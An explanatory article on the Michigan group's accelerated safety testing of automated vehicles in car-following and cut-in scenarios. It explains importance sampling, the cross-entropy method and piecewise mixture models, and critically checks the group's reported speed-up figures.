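# Accelerated safety testing of automated vehicles in car-following and cut-in scenarios: the work of Huei Peng, Ding Zhao and colleagues

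## Why crashes are too rare to measure by ordinary testing

Accelerated evaluation estimates how often an automated vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic, without the enormous driving distances normally needed to observe crashes. In this work, an automated vehicle is one that controls its own speed and braking. Testers place it, usually in simulation, among human drivers who behave more dangerously than real ones, then mathematically correct the results to reflect real traffic. A group at the University of Michigan developed the method from 2015 onwards, starting with two situations: the automated vehicle following a human-driven car, and a human driver cutting in ahead of it.

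### The Michigan group and its public case

Huei Peng, a professor of mechanical engineering, led the work and also directed Mcity, the University of Michigan's partnership with industry and government. He supervised Ding Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhao, 2016), which gives the fullest early account of the work. Henry Lam came from the university's department of industrial and operations engineering, and David LeBlanc from its Transportation Research Institute, which collected the driving data. Both sat on Zhao's thesis committee and co-wrote the main papers.

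In *From the Lab to the Street*, a white paper published for Mcity in May 2017, Zhao and Peng (2017) write that a test driver in congested city traffic can cover at most 200 miles in an eight-hour shift. At that rate, one driver working one shift a day would need more than 27 years to reach 2 million miles. Three shifts a day would reduce that to about nine years. (Zhao and Peng mistakenly write that nine years of such driving would yield 100 million miles. Their own rate gives about 2 million, the figure in Mcity's press release.) In that release, *New way to test self-driving cars could cut 99.9% of validation costs* (2017), Peng said that even the largest testing efforts "fall woefully short of what is needed".

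The solution they proposed has a precedent in corrosion testing. Carmakers run a car through salt and humidity on a test track and calculate the long-term rust from the result, rather than leaving the car outdoors for ten years. Zhao and Peng claimed that applying the same idea to traffic could cut the testing needed by a factor of 300 to 100,000.

### How rare crashes are

The group takes its crash frequencies from US statistics for 2013, when vehicles travelled 2.99 trillion miles and had 5.7 million police-reported crashes, of which 30,057 were fatal. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) calculate that this is one police-reported crash about every 530,000 miles and one fatal crash about every 99 million miles. A licensed driver covering the average 14,012 miles a year would have a police-reported crash once in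 38 years and a fatal one once in roughly 7,000 years.

The white paper also gives a much larger number, 11 billion miles, which Zhao and Peng write is how far a vehicle would have to drive to prove, with 80 percent confidence, that it is 90 percent safer than human drivers. They cite no source, but the number almost certainly comes from *Driving to safety*, by Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, which used different criteria. Kalra and Paddock supposed that a fleet's true death rate was 20 percent below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They asked how far the fleet must drive for a statistical test at 95 percent confidence to have an 80 percent chance (the test's power) of detecting the improvement. The answer was 11.34 billion miles, which would take 100 cars 518 years at 25 miles an hour, day and night.

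So the white paper may have mistaken 80 percent power for "80 percent confidence", and it gives the improvement as 90 percent instead of 20. The difference matters because the required distance depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Detecting a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles. Under the white paper's own criterion, Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that a fleet would have to drive about 1.5 billion miles without a death to show, with 80 percent confidence, that its death rate is at most a tenth of the human one. That is still far too many miles for a test fleet, so the argument holds even though the white paper's number is wrong.

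Young (2020) raised a different objection in *Automated Driving System Safety*, arguing that RAND's estimate, like similar ones from MobilEye and Volvo, relies on the Gaussian distribution, an approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does little to undermine the 11-billion-mile figure, because a fleet driving that far at the assumed rate would be involved in about 99 deaths, and Kalra and Paddock consider the approximation usable above 30. The objection matters more for vehicles far safer than human drivers, which might be involved in one death or none during a test.

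### What the existing methods fail to deliver

Road trials give realistic results, but at the frequencies above they produce very few crashes. Zhao and colleagues quote an estimate that a proper trial costs at least $10 million.

Fixed test lists are fast and repeatable. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, for example, tests automatic braking against a stopped car, a slower car and a braking car. But a manufacturer can tune a vehicle to do well on those cases. Zhao quotes a comparison with an SAT exam whose problems the students know in advance. The cases also come mostly from records of crashes that human drivers caused, and automated vehicles may fail in other ways.

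Worst-case searches use optimisation to find the inputs a given vehicle handles worst. Engineers at Michigan had earlier used them to study rollover and jackknifing in articulated vehicles. The searches are good at exposing weaknesses but don't assign probabilities to them, so a regulator or an insurer can't use them to determine how much risk the vehicle carries. They may also work poorly when the manufacturer keeps the control software secret.

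Naive Monte Carlo, called crude Monte Carlo in the papers, simulates traffic events as often as they occur in real driving and counts the crashes. It estimates a real-world crash rate if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. But crashes are then as rare in the simulation as on the road, so nearly every run ends without one.

### The Safety Pilot data

Any such simulation needs a model of human drivers. The group based its models mainly on data from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a programme that recorded the everyday driving of 2,842 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for more than two years. By April 2015 it had logged 34.9 million miles.

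Most of those miles provide little information about the car in front, because only 98 of the vehicles, all sedans, carried a data recorder and a forward-looking MobilEye camera. The camera measured the position of the lane markings and the range, which is the distance from the front of the sedan to the rear of the vehicle ahead. The range error was about 5 percent at 45 metres and 10 percent at 90 metres. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used 1.3 million miles of this driving.

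At the national average, 1.3 million miles of driving include two or three police-reported crashes, too few to estimate a crash rate. The data do contain many examples of ordinary braking and lane changing, and the group fitted probability distributions to these. The dangerous extremes of those distributions are therefore partly extrapolated, and any error in the extrapolation affects every crash rate computed from them.

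### How many naive runs it takes

The probability p that one simulated encounter ends in a crash can be estimated by running n independent encounters, scoring each as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and averaging the scores. Each score has variance p(1−p), so the average has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n).

When n is large the average follows a bell curve, and a confidence interval extends z standard deviations to either side of it. The value of z is 1.28 for 80 percent confidence and 1.96 for 95 percent. An error of one in a million is tiny if p is one in a hundred and useless if p is one in ten million, so the group measures precision by the relative half-width: half the width of the interval, divided by p. Requiring this to be no more than some limit β gives

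z √((1−p)/(pn)) ≤ β,

and solving for n gives

n ≥ z²(1−p)/(β²p).

For a rare event, 1−p is almost 1, so n ≈ (z/β)²/p. The group's standard is 80 percent confidence and a relative half-width of 0.2, which makes (z/β)² about 41. So n is about 41/p, and the expected number of crashes, n times p, is about 41 regardless of p. Testers need to see about that many crashes, and the rarer crashes are, the longer that takes.

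This standard is fairly lenient, because one interval in five will miss the true value. At 95 percent confidence and a relative half-width of 0.1, the test requires about 384/p runs, more than nine times as many.

The same arithmetic applies roughly to miles on the road. A vehicle that crashed as often as American drivers do would need to drive about 22 million miles to have 41 police-reported crashes, and about 4 billion to have 41 fatal ones. A vehicle that crashed half as often would need twice as many miles, so safer vehicles are harder to measure.

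### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is an older statistical technique for studying rare events, used in finance, insurance and telecommunications. It draws samples from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then weights each sample to correct for the change.

Let x stand for everything random in an encounter. For a cut-in, that means the speed of the vehicle changing lanes, the range, and the time to collision (the range divided by the closing speed). Let f(x) be the probability density of x in natural driving, and f\*(x) its density under the accelerated distribution, the riskier one from which the tests come. The likelihood ratio is

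L(x) = f(x)/f\*(x).

Each run that ends in a crash now scores L(x) instead of 1, and every other run still scores 0. If the accelerated distribution makes a manoeuvre a thousand times more common than it is in traffic, a crash from that manoeuvre counts as a thousandth of a crash.

The average of these scores is an unbiased estimate of p, and the proof takes one line. Write I(x) for the indicator that equals 1 when x leads to a crash and 0 when it doesn't. The expected score under the accelerated distribution is

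∫ I(x) [f(x)/f\*(x)] f\*(x) dx = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = p.

The altered density f\* cancels, provided it is not zero at any crash that natural driving could produce, because no weight can account for a crash that the tests can never generate. The estimate is unbiased in the sense that it is correct on average for the fitted model of human driving. The weights do not correct any errors in how that model represents real drivers.

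An unbiased estimate can still be a noisy one. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of runs required becomes

n ≥ (z²/β²) (E\*[I L²]/p² − 1),

where E\* denotes an average under the accelerated distribution. Everything depends on choosing f\* so that the term in brackets is small. A bad choice, with a few crashes carrying enormous weights, can be worse than naive sampling.

In a simple example, X follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a "crash" occurs when X exceeds 14. The exact probability of a crash is e⁻¹⁴, or about 8.3 in 10 million, so naive sampling needs about 49 million draws to meet the group's standard.

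If we instead draw from an exponential distribution with mean 14, about 37 percent of the draws exceed 14. The likelihood ratio is 14e^(−13x/14), so a draw just above 14 counts as about 1/32,000 of an event, and a draw of 20 as roughly 1/8,000,000. The term in brackets is now 18.7, and multiplying it by 41 gives about 770 draws, roughly 64,000 times fewer than before.

The choice of 14 as the mean affects how many draws are needed. A mean of 2 is still too low, and the same precision takes about 60,000 draws. A mean of 100 is too high and takes about 2,300.

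In theory, the perfect choice is the zero-variance distribution, which is natural driving restricted to the cases that crash: f\*(x) = f(x)/p where x leads to a crash, and zero elsewhere. Every run then ends in a crash and every likelihood ratio equals p, so a single run gives the exact answer. But the formula contains p, which is what the tester set out to find. In the example, the perfect density is e¹⁴e⁻ˣ for x above 14, and writing down the factor e¹⁴ requires already knowing that the probability is e⁻¹⁴.

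The difficulty is even greater with a vehicle, because nobody knows beforehand which manoeuvres will cause a crash despite its braking. The group therefore tried to approximate the zero-variance distribution. For cut-ins, it used the cross-entropy method, which improves the accelerated distribution over successive small batches of tests. For car-following, it solved an optimisation problem before the tests began.

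## The car-following method and its results

The group's first car-following method, in 2015, made the lead vehicle drive more dangerously but had no way to correct the results for this. Zhao and colleagues added the correction in their main car-following paper, published online in 2016 and in a journal in 2018.

### The first version

*Accelerated evaluation of automated vehicles using extracted naturalistic driving data* (Peng, Bao and colleagues, 2016) is the printed version of that first attempt. It describes a simulation in which an automated vehicle drives between two human-driven vehicles in one lane. The driving data came from an earlier Michigan programme in which 108 people each drove an instrumented car for about six weeks, covering 213,000 miles in total.

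The group took more than 1.5 million pairs of accelerations from these trips, with the two values in each pair 0.3 seconds apart, and sorted the pairs into speed bands 1 mph wide. For each band, it fitted a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell curves, to the joint distribution of the current acceleration and the next one. Four curves gave the model enough flexibility without overfitting. The simulation then drew each new acceleration of the lead vehicle at random, given the vehicle's current speed and acceleration.

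An earlier model by Peng and a colleague simulated the driver of the rear car, including human mistakes. The simulated driver can misjudge the closing speed, react late or look away from the road.

Most of the probability in the lead-vehicle model is near zero acceleration, which represents uneventful cruising. The group removed the most probable 99.5 percent of the driving and simulated the rest, so the lead vehicle constantly braked and accelerated harshly. The two automated vehicles that followed it had the same cruise control, but their emergency braking imitated that of two production cars, a Volvo V60 and an Infiniti M37S. The design that braked harder travelled further between frontal crashes. Drivers behind hit both designs about equally often, mostly through inattention. Emergency braking was active in only 2.5 percent of those rear crashes for one design and 4 percent for the other.

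To measure the acceleration, Zhao replaced the automated vehicle with the simulated error-prone human driver and got a crash every 6.98 miles. Americans had one police-reported rear-end crash per 817,000 miles in 2013. Zhao halved that distance to allow for unreported crashes, which gives a ratio of about 58,500. The ratio compares a simulation with national statistics, so any error in the driver models affects it, and it doesn't measure how much less testing is needed for the same precision.

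Zhao acknowledges that the first version gives only a relative score, not a real-world crash rate. Crashes in natural driving usually follow some ordinary driving, which the truncated model can't generate, so no weighting can recover the real-world rate. Even the ranking needs some caution, because the vehicle that copes best with a permanently erratic lead driver might not be the safest in normal traffic.

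### Why sampling at every step is harder

The group's cut-in model makes a random draw only once, at the moment of the lane change, and everything after that is determined. In car-following, the lead driver keeps adjusting speed, so the simulation needs a new random draw every 0.3 seconds, up to 118 per run.

The likelihood ratio of the whole run is the product of the ratios at each step, so small mismatches compound. A run with a ratio of 1.1 at every step gets a weight of about 77,000, while a run with a ratio of 0.9 at every step gets a weight of about 1 in 250,000. Weights that vary this much make the estimate very noisy.

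The draws also have to reinforce one another to cause a crash. Zhao showed this with a deliberately simple baseline that replaced the bell-shaped noise in the lead vehicle's acceleration with a uniform distribution extending three standard deviations to either side. Large draws became much more common, but they were as likely to be positive as negative, and most cancelled out before they could change the vehicle's speed much. The few crashes that occurred mostly had tiny weights, and the estimate had still not converged after a million runs.

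The baseline's uniform distribution also stopped at three standard deviations, so it could never produce a larger push, yet about 27 percent of natural runs of 118 draws contain at least one. Its estimate would therefore have been too low however long it ran. The baseline shows that random agitation isn't enough, but it is a weak comparison for the group's own method.

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019) object in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* that accelerated evaluation becomes exponentially harder to calibrate as the number of random variables grows. They used reinforcement learning for their own car-following case. Zhao and colleagues avoided a blind search through 118 dimensions by using models of both vehicles that were simple enough for an optimiser to handle.

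### Two vehicles as linear equations

The main paper uses 163,332 car-following events from the Safety Pilot data. Each lasted more than 50 seconds, with a range of at most 90 metres and no lane changes or cut-ins. The lead vehicle's next acceleration is a linear function of its current acceleration and speed, plus noise:

a(k+1) = h₀ + h₁a(k) + h₂v(k) + e(k).

Here k counts the steps, and e(k) is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The fitted value of h₁ is 0.85, so most of the acceleration carries over from one step to the next. The value of h₂ is −0.0014, so speed has very little influence. The value of σ is 0.39 m/s².

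A single push of that size is barely noticeable, but pushes in the same direction accumulate. Eight consecutive pushes of −1.2 m/s², each about three standard deviations, take the lead vehicle from steady cruising to braking at nearly 6 m/s² in 2.4 seconds.

The model of the automated vehicle is also linear. The vehicle starts at 20 metres per second (45 mph), 40 metres behind a lead vehicle going at the same speed. A controller adjusts the engine and brake force mainly in proportion to how far the gap differs from 40 metres and how fast it is closing or opening. A small third term corrects errors that persist.

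At any step, the state of the two vehicles consists of the lead vehicle's acceleration, the two speeds, the force on the automated vehicle, and the range. Each of these five numbers is a linear function of all five at the previous step and the new noise. Applying this rule repeatedly makes the range at any later step a linear function of all the noise up to that point.

### Finding the most probable crash

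Countless noise sequences lead to a crash, but most are so improbable that they hardly affect the crash rate. The method therefore searches for the most probable sequence that leads to a crash.

It starts by choosing a step k\* at which the crash is to happen. The probability density of a noise sequence is proportional to

exp(−Σe(k)²/(2σ²)),

so the most probable sequence is the one with the smallest sum of squares. The optimiser minimises Σe(k)², subject to the range being zero or less at step k\*. It also has to respect physical limits on speed, acceleration and force, and to keep each push within about 1.2 m/s². The quantity to minimise is quadratic and all the constraints are linear, which makes this a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

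The solution gives a shift b(k) for each step k. In the accelerated tests, the noise at step k has mean b(k) instead of zero but keeps its natural standard deviation. The lead vehicle's motion therefore varies randomly around its motion in the most probable crash, so the tests also cover neighbouring crashes, and many runs can still end safely.

Because real crashes don't all happen at the same moment, the group solves the quadratic program separately for every possible crash time k\*, leaving out the earliest steps, when no manoeuvre could cause a crash that soon. For each run, they pick one of these times at random, with equal probability, and use the matching schedule. The crash may come earlier or later than planned, or not at all.

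The weight must account for both kinds of randomness. Suppose there are M possible crash times, and write φ for the density of the natural noise and b_j for the schedule that belongs to the j-th time. The likelihood ratio of a run is

L = ∏φ(e(k)) / [(1/M) Σⱼ ∏φ(e(k) − b_j(k))],

where the products run over all the steps before the run ended and the sum runs over the M schedules. The top is the density of the lead vehicle's behaviour in natural driving. The bottom is its average density over all the schedules, including the ones that this run didn't use. The averaging keeps the weights under control, because a crash that is improbable under one schedule may be quite probable under another.

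Scoring then works as in ordinary importance sampling, and the tests continue until the estimate reaches the group's usual standard of precision.

### The results

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to conflicts, crashes and injuries. A conflict occurs when the range falls below 30 feet, whether or not a crash follows, so the optimiser's target range for conflicts is 30 feet instead of zero. An injury means a moderate-to-fatal injury to the automated vehicle's passengers. The simulation scores each crash by the probability of such an injury, which a published statistical model calculates from the impact speed.

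| Event | Naive simulations | Accelerated simulations | Speed-up factor (simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 |
| Injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 |
| Conflict | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 |

The naive count of 430 million implies a crash probability of about one in ten million per run. Conflicts are roughly 400 times more common, and the naive method needs correspondingly fewer runs to measure them. The accelerated method takes between 3,000 and 4,000 runs in every case, so its advantage comes almost entirely from the rarity of the event. (Injuries take about as many naive runs as crashes because only a crash can score anything.)

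The accelerated and naive estimates also converged to the same values, which shows that the weights are right, though only for this driver model. The check is useful because importance sampling can look precise before a rare crash with a large weight turns up. Running 430 million naive simulations to confirm the result was possible only because the models need so little computation.

Zhao describes an example of a crash in which the lead vehicle speeds up and slows down repeatedly, then brakes hard from a high speed. Each time the lead vehicle speeds up, the gap widens and the automated vehicle accelerates to catch up. If the lead vehicle brakes just as the automated vehicle overshoots, the automated vehicle is travelling too fast and closing in. Zhao writes that this pattern occurred frequently in the accelerated tests but was absent from the Euro NCAP and ISO tests of the time, and suggests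 that regulators might consider such manoeuvres for certification.

### The claim about 1,000 miles

Zhao and Peng presented these results to the public in the Mcity white paper, where they write that driving 1,000 miles under their method is equivalent to driving 300,000 to 100 million miles on ordinary roads. The abstract of Zhao's thesis includes the same claim, and the conclusion of the car-following paper has a similar sentence about 1,000 miles.

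The range of 300 to 100,000 matches the car-following results, 328 for conflicts and 112,000 for crashes, but those are ratios of the number of simulation runs. They equal ratios of miles only if accelerated and naive runs cover the same distance on average. There is no reason to expect that, because a crash ends a run early and the accelerated lead vehicle drives at different speeds. Road miles also include much driving with no vehicle close ahead, which the simulation leaves out, so the ratio in miles could be larger than the ratio in runs.

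The published settings don't allow a conversion, because they give the duration of a car-following event as 114 seconds but also list 119 steps of 0.3 seconds, which comes to 35.7 seconds. The claim about miles may be roughly right, but the car-following results don't establish it.

The lower end of the range is the gain for estimating how often the vehicle comes within 30 feet of the one ahead, and the upper end is the gain for estimating how often it crashes. Both figures come from one simulated controller in one traffic situation. A thousand accelerated miles of car-following would provide no information about pedestrians or junctions, for example, while 100 million miles on the road would provide a lot.

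Zhao and Peng also write that the approach can eliminate up to 99.9 percent of the cost and time needed to show, with 80 percent confidence, that a vehicle is 90 percent safer than human drivers. That is a reduction by a factor of 1,000, well below their own upper figure of 100,000. But the experiments measured the number of runs needed to estimate one vehicle's crash rate to within 20 percent, and included no comparison with human drivers.

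### How far to trust the crash rate

The method's biggest weakness is its model of the lead driver, which makes hard braking almost impossible. The fitted equation gives the lead vehicle's acceleration a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of roughly 0.75 m/s², so braking at 6 m/s² is about eight standard deviations from the mean. Real drivers brake that hard when, for example, a child runs into the road. The group also smoothed the recorded accelerations with a moving average before fitting the model, which lowers the peaks of short, sharp braking.

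The main paper uses a single Gaussian, which is less realistic than the four Gaussian curves the first version had for every speed band. The group accepted this to get a correction that works, because a single Gaussian makes the optimisation quadratic. For cut-ins, the group later moved to piecewise mixture distributions, which were more accurate and efficient than single distributions, according to *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (2016).

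Zhao reran the evaluation with different values of the noise parameter σ to test its effect. The thesis gives the range as "±10" without a unit, presumably meaning 10 percent. The estimated crash rate varied exponentially with σ, and Zhao concludes that an accurate model of human behaviour is crucial.

To estimate the effect roughly, suppose a crash happened whenever a single Gaussian quantity exceeded some threshold. For a crash probability of one in ten million, the threshold would be 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the standard deviation by 10 percent would then make crashes about 11 times more common, and lowering it by 10 percent would make them about 26 times rarer. The real simulation is more complicated, but an error of this kind would be far larger than the 20 percent margin that the statistical procedure guarantees. The model is also based on data from about a hundred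 cars in Ann Arbor, and Zhao warns that drivers elsewhere may behave differently.

The second weakness is that the method assumes the tester knows the automated vehicle's equations and that they are linear. Manufacturers keep their software secret, and production vehicles typically switch between gentle cruise control and emergency braking, which is not linear. Zhao's earlier designs had separate emergency braking, but the vehicle in the main paper has a single controller. With the published settings, if it is 5 m from the lead vehicle and closing at 10 m/s, it brakes at only about 6 m/s², although its limit is 9.8 m/s². Its crash rate is therefore a poor estimate of a real car's.

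The weights depend only on what the lead vehicle does, so they remain correct even if the equations for the automated vehicle are wrong. But wrong equations would make the method less efficient. The optimiser would target the wrong crashes, and the estimate might need far more than 3,840 runs, or fail to converge in any reasonable time. The experiment couldn't measure how serious this problem is, because the simulated vehicle followed essentially the same equations that the optimiser used. The group and others later developed methods for vehicles whose software is unknown.

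The lead vehicle's motion also depends only on its own speed and acceleration, so it never responds to the automated vehicle behind it. Zhao describes the chapter as a study of dynamic interactions, but only the automated vehicle reacts to the other. This assumption is probably tolerable for car-following, since drivers mostly watch the road ahead. It would be much worse for merging, where each driver responds to the other.

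Finally, the crash rate covers only some kinds of crash. The simulations assume perfect sensors and a flat road, and each run ends at the first impact. The main paper also drops the third vehicle, so the crash rate excludes cases where the automated vehicle brakes violently to avoid the car ahead and is hit from behind.

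## Cut-ins: adaptive sampling and piecewise mixture models

Each cut-in required only three random numbers, so the group no longer needed the vehicle's equations. They could run small batches of tests, see which cut-ins ended in a crash, and shift the accelerated distribution towards those.

### The cut-in model

The Safety Pilot sedans recorded 403,581 lane changes by other drivers, at speeds of 2 to 40 m/s and ranges of up to 75 metres. In about 173,600 of them, the sedan was faster than the vehicle moving in ahead, so the gap was closing. (Zhao and colleagues report both 173,692 and 173,592.) They modelled only these closing cut-ins and assumed that the driver holds a constant speed after cutting in. The model therefore excludes drivers who cut in and then brake, which seems at least as dangerous.

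The three variables are the speed of the vehicle changing lanes, the range and the time to collision, all measured when that vehicle's centre line crosses the lane marking. The simulation draws the speed directly from the recorded speeds. The group fitted distributions to the reciprocals of the range and the time to collision, so that short ranges and short times become large values in the tail.

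The group used software to compare how well 17 types of distribution fitted the data. A Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, fitted the reciprocal of the range best. The group chose an exponential distribution for the reciprocal of the time to collision because it is simpler than a Pareto and fitted almost as well. Its mean falls as speed rises. At a given speed, range and time to collision looked nearly independent in the data, so the simulation draws them separately, an assumption that later work drops. Dividing the range by the time to collision gives the closing speed, and adding that to the other vehicle's speed gives the automated vehicle's speed.

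The automated vehicle has adaptive cruise control with a target gap of two seconds. Emergency braking takes over when the time to collision falls below a threshold that depends on speed. The braking is modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo V60 and has a target of 10 m/s², though Zhao caps it at 8 m/s² in the thesis to allow for tyres and road conditions. The quadratic program from the car-following work could not have handled such a vehicle.

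### Tuning by hand

In the first version, Zhao chose the accelerated distribution by hand. Naive Monte Carlo took 6.13 million runs to estimate the crash rate to the group's usual standard, and the accelerated tests took 114,000. Both estimates converged to the same value.

That is a 54-fold reduction in the number of cut-ins, but the thesis gives the speed-up as 6,300, a figure based on miles. The Safety Pilot sedans encountered a closing cut-in once every 7.64 miles, so encountering 6.13 million of them would take about 47 million miles of driving. An accelerated run covers only the cut-in itself, about 350 feet on average, so 114,000 runs add up to 7,480 miles.

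So a factor of about 117 comes from skipping the uneventful driving between cut-ins, which a naive simulation also skips. Importance sampling contributes the remaining factor of 54. The figure in miles is a reasonable comparison with a road trial, but the factor of 54 is more relevant for choosing between two ways of running a simulation.

### How tuning can backfire

Zhao then used the same hand-tuned distribution to estimate the rate of conflicts, in which the range falls below 30 feet. Naive testing converged after 5,900 runs, but the accelerated tests had not converged after 100,000.

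The exponential example from earlier shows how this can happen. The probability that X exceeds 1 is about 37 percent. Naive sampling needs about 71 draws to estimate it, while sampling from the mean-14 distribution, which worked well for values above 14, needs about 280.

Most of the draws now land too far out. About 93 percent exceed 1, but a draw of 14 counts as only about 1/32,000 of an event, while a draw just above 1 counts as 5.5 events. In natural sampling, 95 percent of the values above 1 lie between 1 and 4. Only 18 percent of the accelerated draws fall in that range, so the estimate varies a lot with how many do.

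Conflicts occur in nearly 1 percent of closing cut-ins, mostly in fairly ordinary ones, but a distribution tuned for crashes concentrates runs on extreme ones. Using it to estimate the conflict rate still gives an unbiased result, but takes longer than unaccelerated testing. Testers therefore need a new distribution whenever the event of interest changes, and possibly whenever the vehicle does.

### The cross-entropy method

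The cross-entropy method, which Rubinstein proposed, automates this choice. The tester picks a family of distributions g_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, and looks for the member closest to the zero-variance distribution. The density of that distribution is If/p, where, as before, f is the natural density, p is the crash probability, and I is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

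∫ (I(x)f(x)/p) log[(I(x)f(x)/p)/g_θ(x)] dx.

Only the g_θ inside the logarithm depends on θ, and p is a constant. Making the divergence as small as possible is therefore the same as making

∫ I(x) f(x) log g_θ(x) dx

as large as possible. The unknown p has dropped out, which is what makes the method usable. The tester can estimate the integral from a batch of tests, weighting each crash by its likelihood ratio L.

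Zhao and colleagues built their family by exponential tilting, which multiplies a density by e^(θx) and rescales it so that it still integrates to 1. Tilting an exponential distribution gives another exponential with a different mean, and the best new mean has a simple formula:

new mean = Σ I(xₙ)L(xₙ)xₙ / Σ I(xₙ)L(xₙ).

This is the weighted average of x over the runs that crashed. The procedure is then:

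1. Draw a batch of cut-ins from the current accelerated distribution and simulate them.
2. Keep the ones that crash and calculate their likelihood ratios.
3. Move the mean of each variable to the weighted average over those crashes.
4. Repeat with the new distribution until the means settle, then run the tests that produce the final estimate.

The first step fails if the batch contains no crashes, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. At the crash probability in the group's later cut-in studies, only about one in 1,350 batches of 1,000 natural cut-ins would contain a crash. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, solved this by relaxing the definition of a crash. At first, a run counted as a crash if the range or the time to collision fell below a generous threshold. They lowered the thresholds from one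 batch of 1,000 to the next, until only real crashes counted.

In the exponential example, a tester who wants the probability that X exceeds 14 could begin by counting anything above 3. About 50 of 1,000 natural draws qualify, and their average is about 4. The tester then draws a second batch of 1,000 with mean 4. About 30 of these exceed 14, enough to use the real threshold, and their weighted average is about 15. The two small batches have therefore given the tester a mean to use without guessing. With a mean of 15, the final estimate needs about 770 draws, the same as with the mean of 14 that seemed a good choice before.

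### What the search found

Zhao and colleagues ran separate searches for conflicts and crashes, and the resulting distributions were so different that one setting could not serve for both. For conflicts, the search mainly changed the range and barely changed the time to collision. It raised the mean reciprocal range by about 0.12 per metre, which puts the mean above 0.11 per metre, the value at 30 feet. For crashes, it changed the time to collision but had little effect on the range, because the emergency braking reacts to time to collision.

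| Event | Naive simulations | Adaptive simulations | Speed-up factor (simulations) | Speed-up factor (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 5,900 | 364 | 16 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 6.13 million | 57,700 | 106 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 6.12 million | 36,300 | 169 | 18,600 |

The search halved the number of runs needed for crashes compared with tuning by hand. For conflicts, where tuning by hand had failed, it gave a 16-fold gain over the naive count, but the table leaves out the runs used by the search itself. That search used ten batches of 100 runs. If each of the three speed bands had its own batches, as Zhao and colleagues seem to describe, the search took 3,000 runs, and the total of about 3,400 is more than half the naive count. The adaptive method is hardly worth using for an event this common.

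The factor of 106 for crashes is also far below the 112,000 for car-following. Crashes were about 70 times more common per run in cut-ins, so naive testing needed fewer runs. The accelerated tests also needed 15 times as many runs as in car-following, which suggests that the accelerated distribution was still some way from ideal.

One possible reason is how the group treated range. Exponential tilting doesn't work on a Pareto distribution, because its tail is so heavy that the rescaling factor is infinite, so the group used an exponential approximation in the tests. An exponential tail falls off much faster, so cut-ins at very short range may occur less often in the accelerated tests than in traffic, and any that end in a crash carry large weights.

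### Fitting the tail separately

A more basic problem is that the curves may describe dangerous driving poorly. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the recorded data as a whole most probable. Nearly all recorded cut-ins are harmless, so they determine the shape of the whole curve, including its dangerous tail. A slightly better fit to thousands of ordinary cut-ins can outweigh a large error in the fit to the few dozen close calls that matter for the crash rate.

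A piecewise mixture distribution avoids this by dividing the values into intervals and fitting each separately. Its density is

f(x) = Σ πᵢ fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ is a curve that is zero outside interval i, and πᵢ is the share of the data in that interval. Peng co-wrote the conference paper that introduced this to the project, *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*, but not the longer version by Huang and colleagues, which explains the search in detail.

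They fitted the reciprocal of the range with three exponential pieces. They fitted the reciprocal of the time to collision with two pieces, a mixture of two normal curves for ordinary cut-ins and an exponential for the tail. The fitted curves can jump where two pieces meet, but this does not harm the sampling.

The only evidence that the new curves are more accurate is plots against the data, with no goodness-of-fit statistic and no test on data held back from the fitting. The tail piece fits the rare recorded cut-ins better, but its exponential shape is still an assumption for cut-ins more extreme than any recorded.

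### Tilting and reweighting the pieces

The pieces also make the accelerated distribution more flexible. With a single exponential, the search can only stretch the whole curve. With several pieces it can decide how many tests go to each interval and how to distribute them inside it:

f\*(x) = Σ wᵢ exp(θᵢx − κᵢ(θᵢ)) fᵢ(x).

Here wᵢ is the new share of tests for interval i, θᵢ tilts that piece towards larger or smaller values, and κᵢ(θᵢ) is the constant that keeps the piece's total probability at 1. The cross-entropy updates are again weighted averages. The updated wᵢ is the weighted share of crashes that fell in interval i, and the updated θᵢ makes the piece's mean match the weighted mean of the crashes in that interval.

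If a batch contains no crashes in some interval, the formula sets that interval's share to zero. Later batches never draw from it, so no crash can be found there and the share stays at zero. The final estimate may then be too low, with nothing in the results to show it. Huang and colleagues suggest a lower limit on the share, such as 0.01, which uses about one test in a hundred. If a piece has no crashes, they keep its previous tilt or go back to the natural curve.

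They kept the boundaries between the pieces fixed in the main experiment. For cut-ins at 5 to 15 m/s they also tried moving the boundaries outwards when the tail piece produced too few crashes, and the confidence interval narrowed faster. They had no systematic way of choosing the boundaries and described this as an open question.

### How much the pieces save

The piecewise version needed an average of 7,840 runs over ten repetitions to reach the usual standard, and the single-curve version needed 12,320. Huang and colleagues estimated that naive Monte Carlo would need 55 million. They calculated that number from the estimated crash probability, 0.74 in a million, without running the simulations, so unlike the earlier results, these weren't checked directly against naive testing.

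The reported speed-up of about 7,000 in simulations is 55 million divided by 7,840. This excludes the search, which took another 24,000 runs for the piecewise version and 30,000 for the single curve. Including those runs brings the totals to 31,840 and 42,320, and reduces the piecewise speed-up to about 1,700. The piecewise version then needs 25 percent fewer runs than the single curve, rather than 36 percent fewer.

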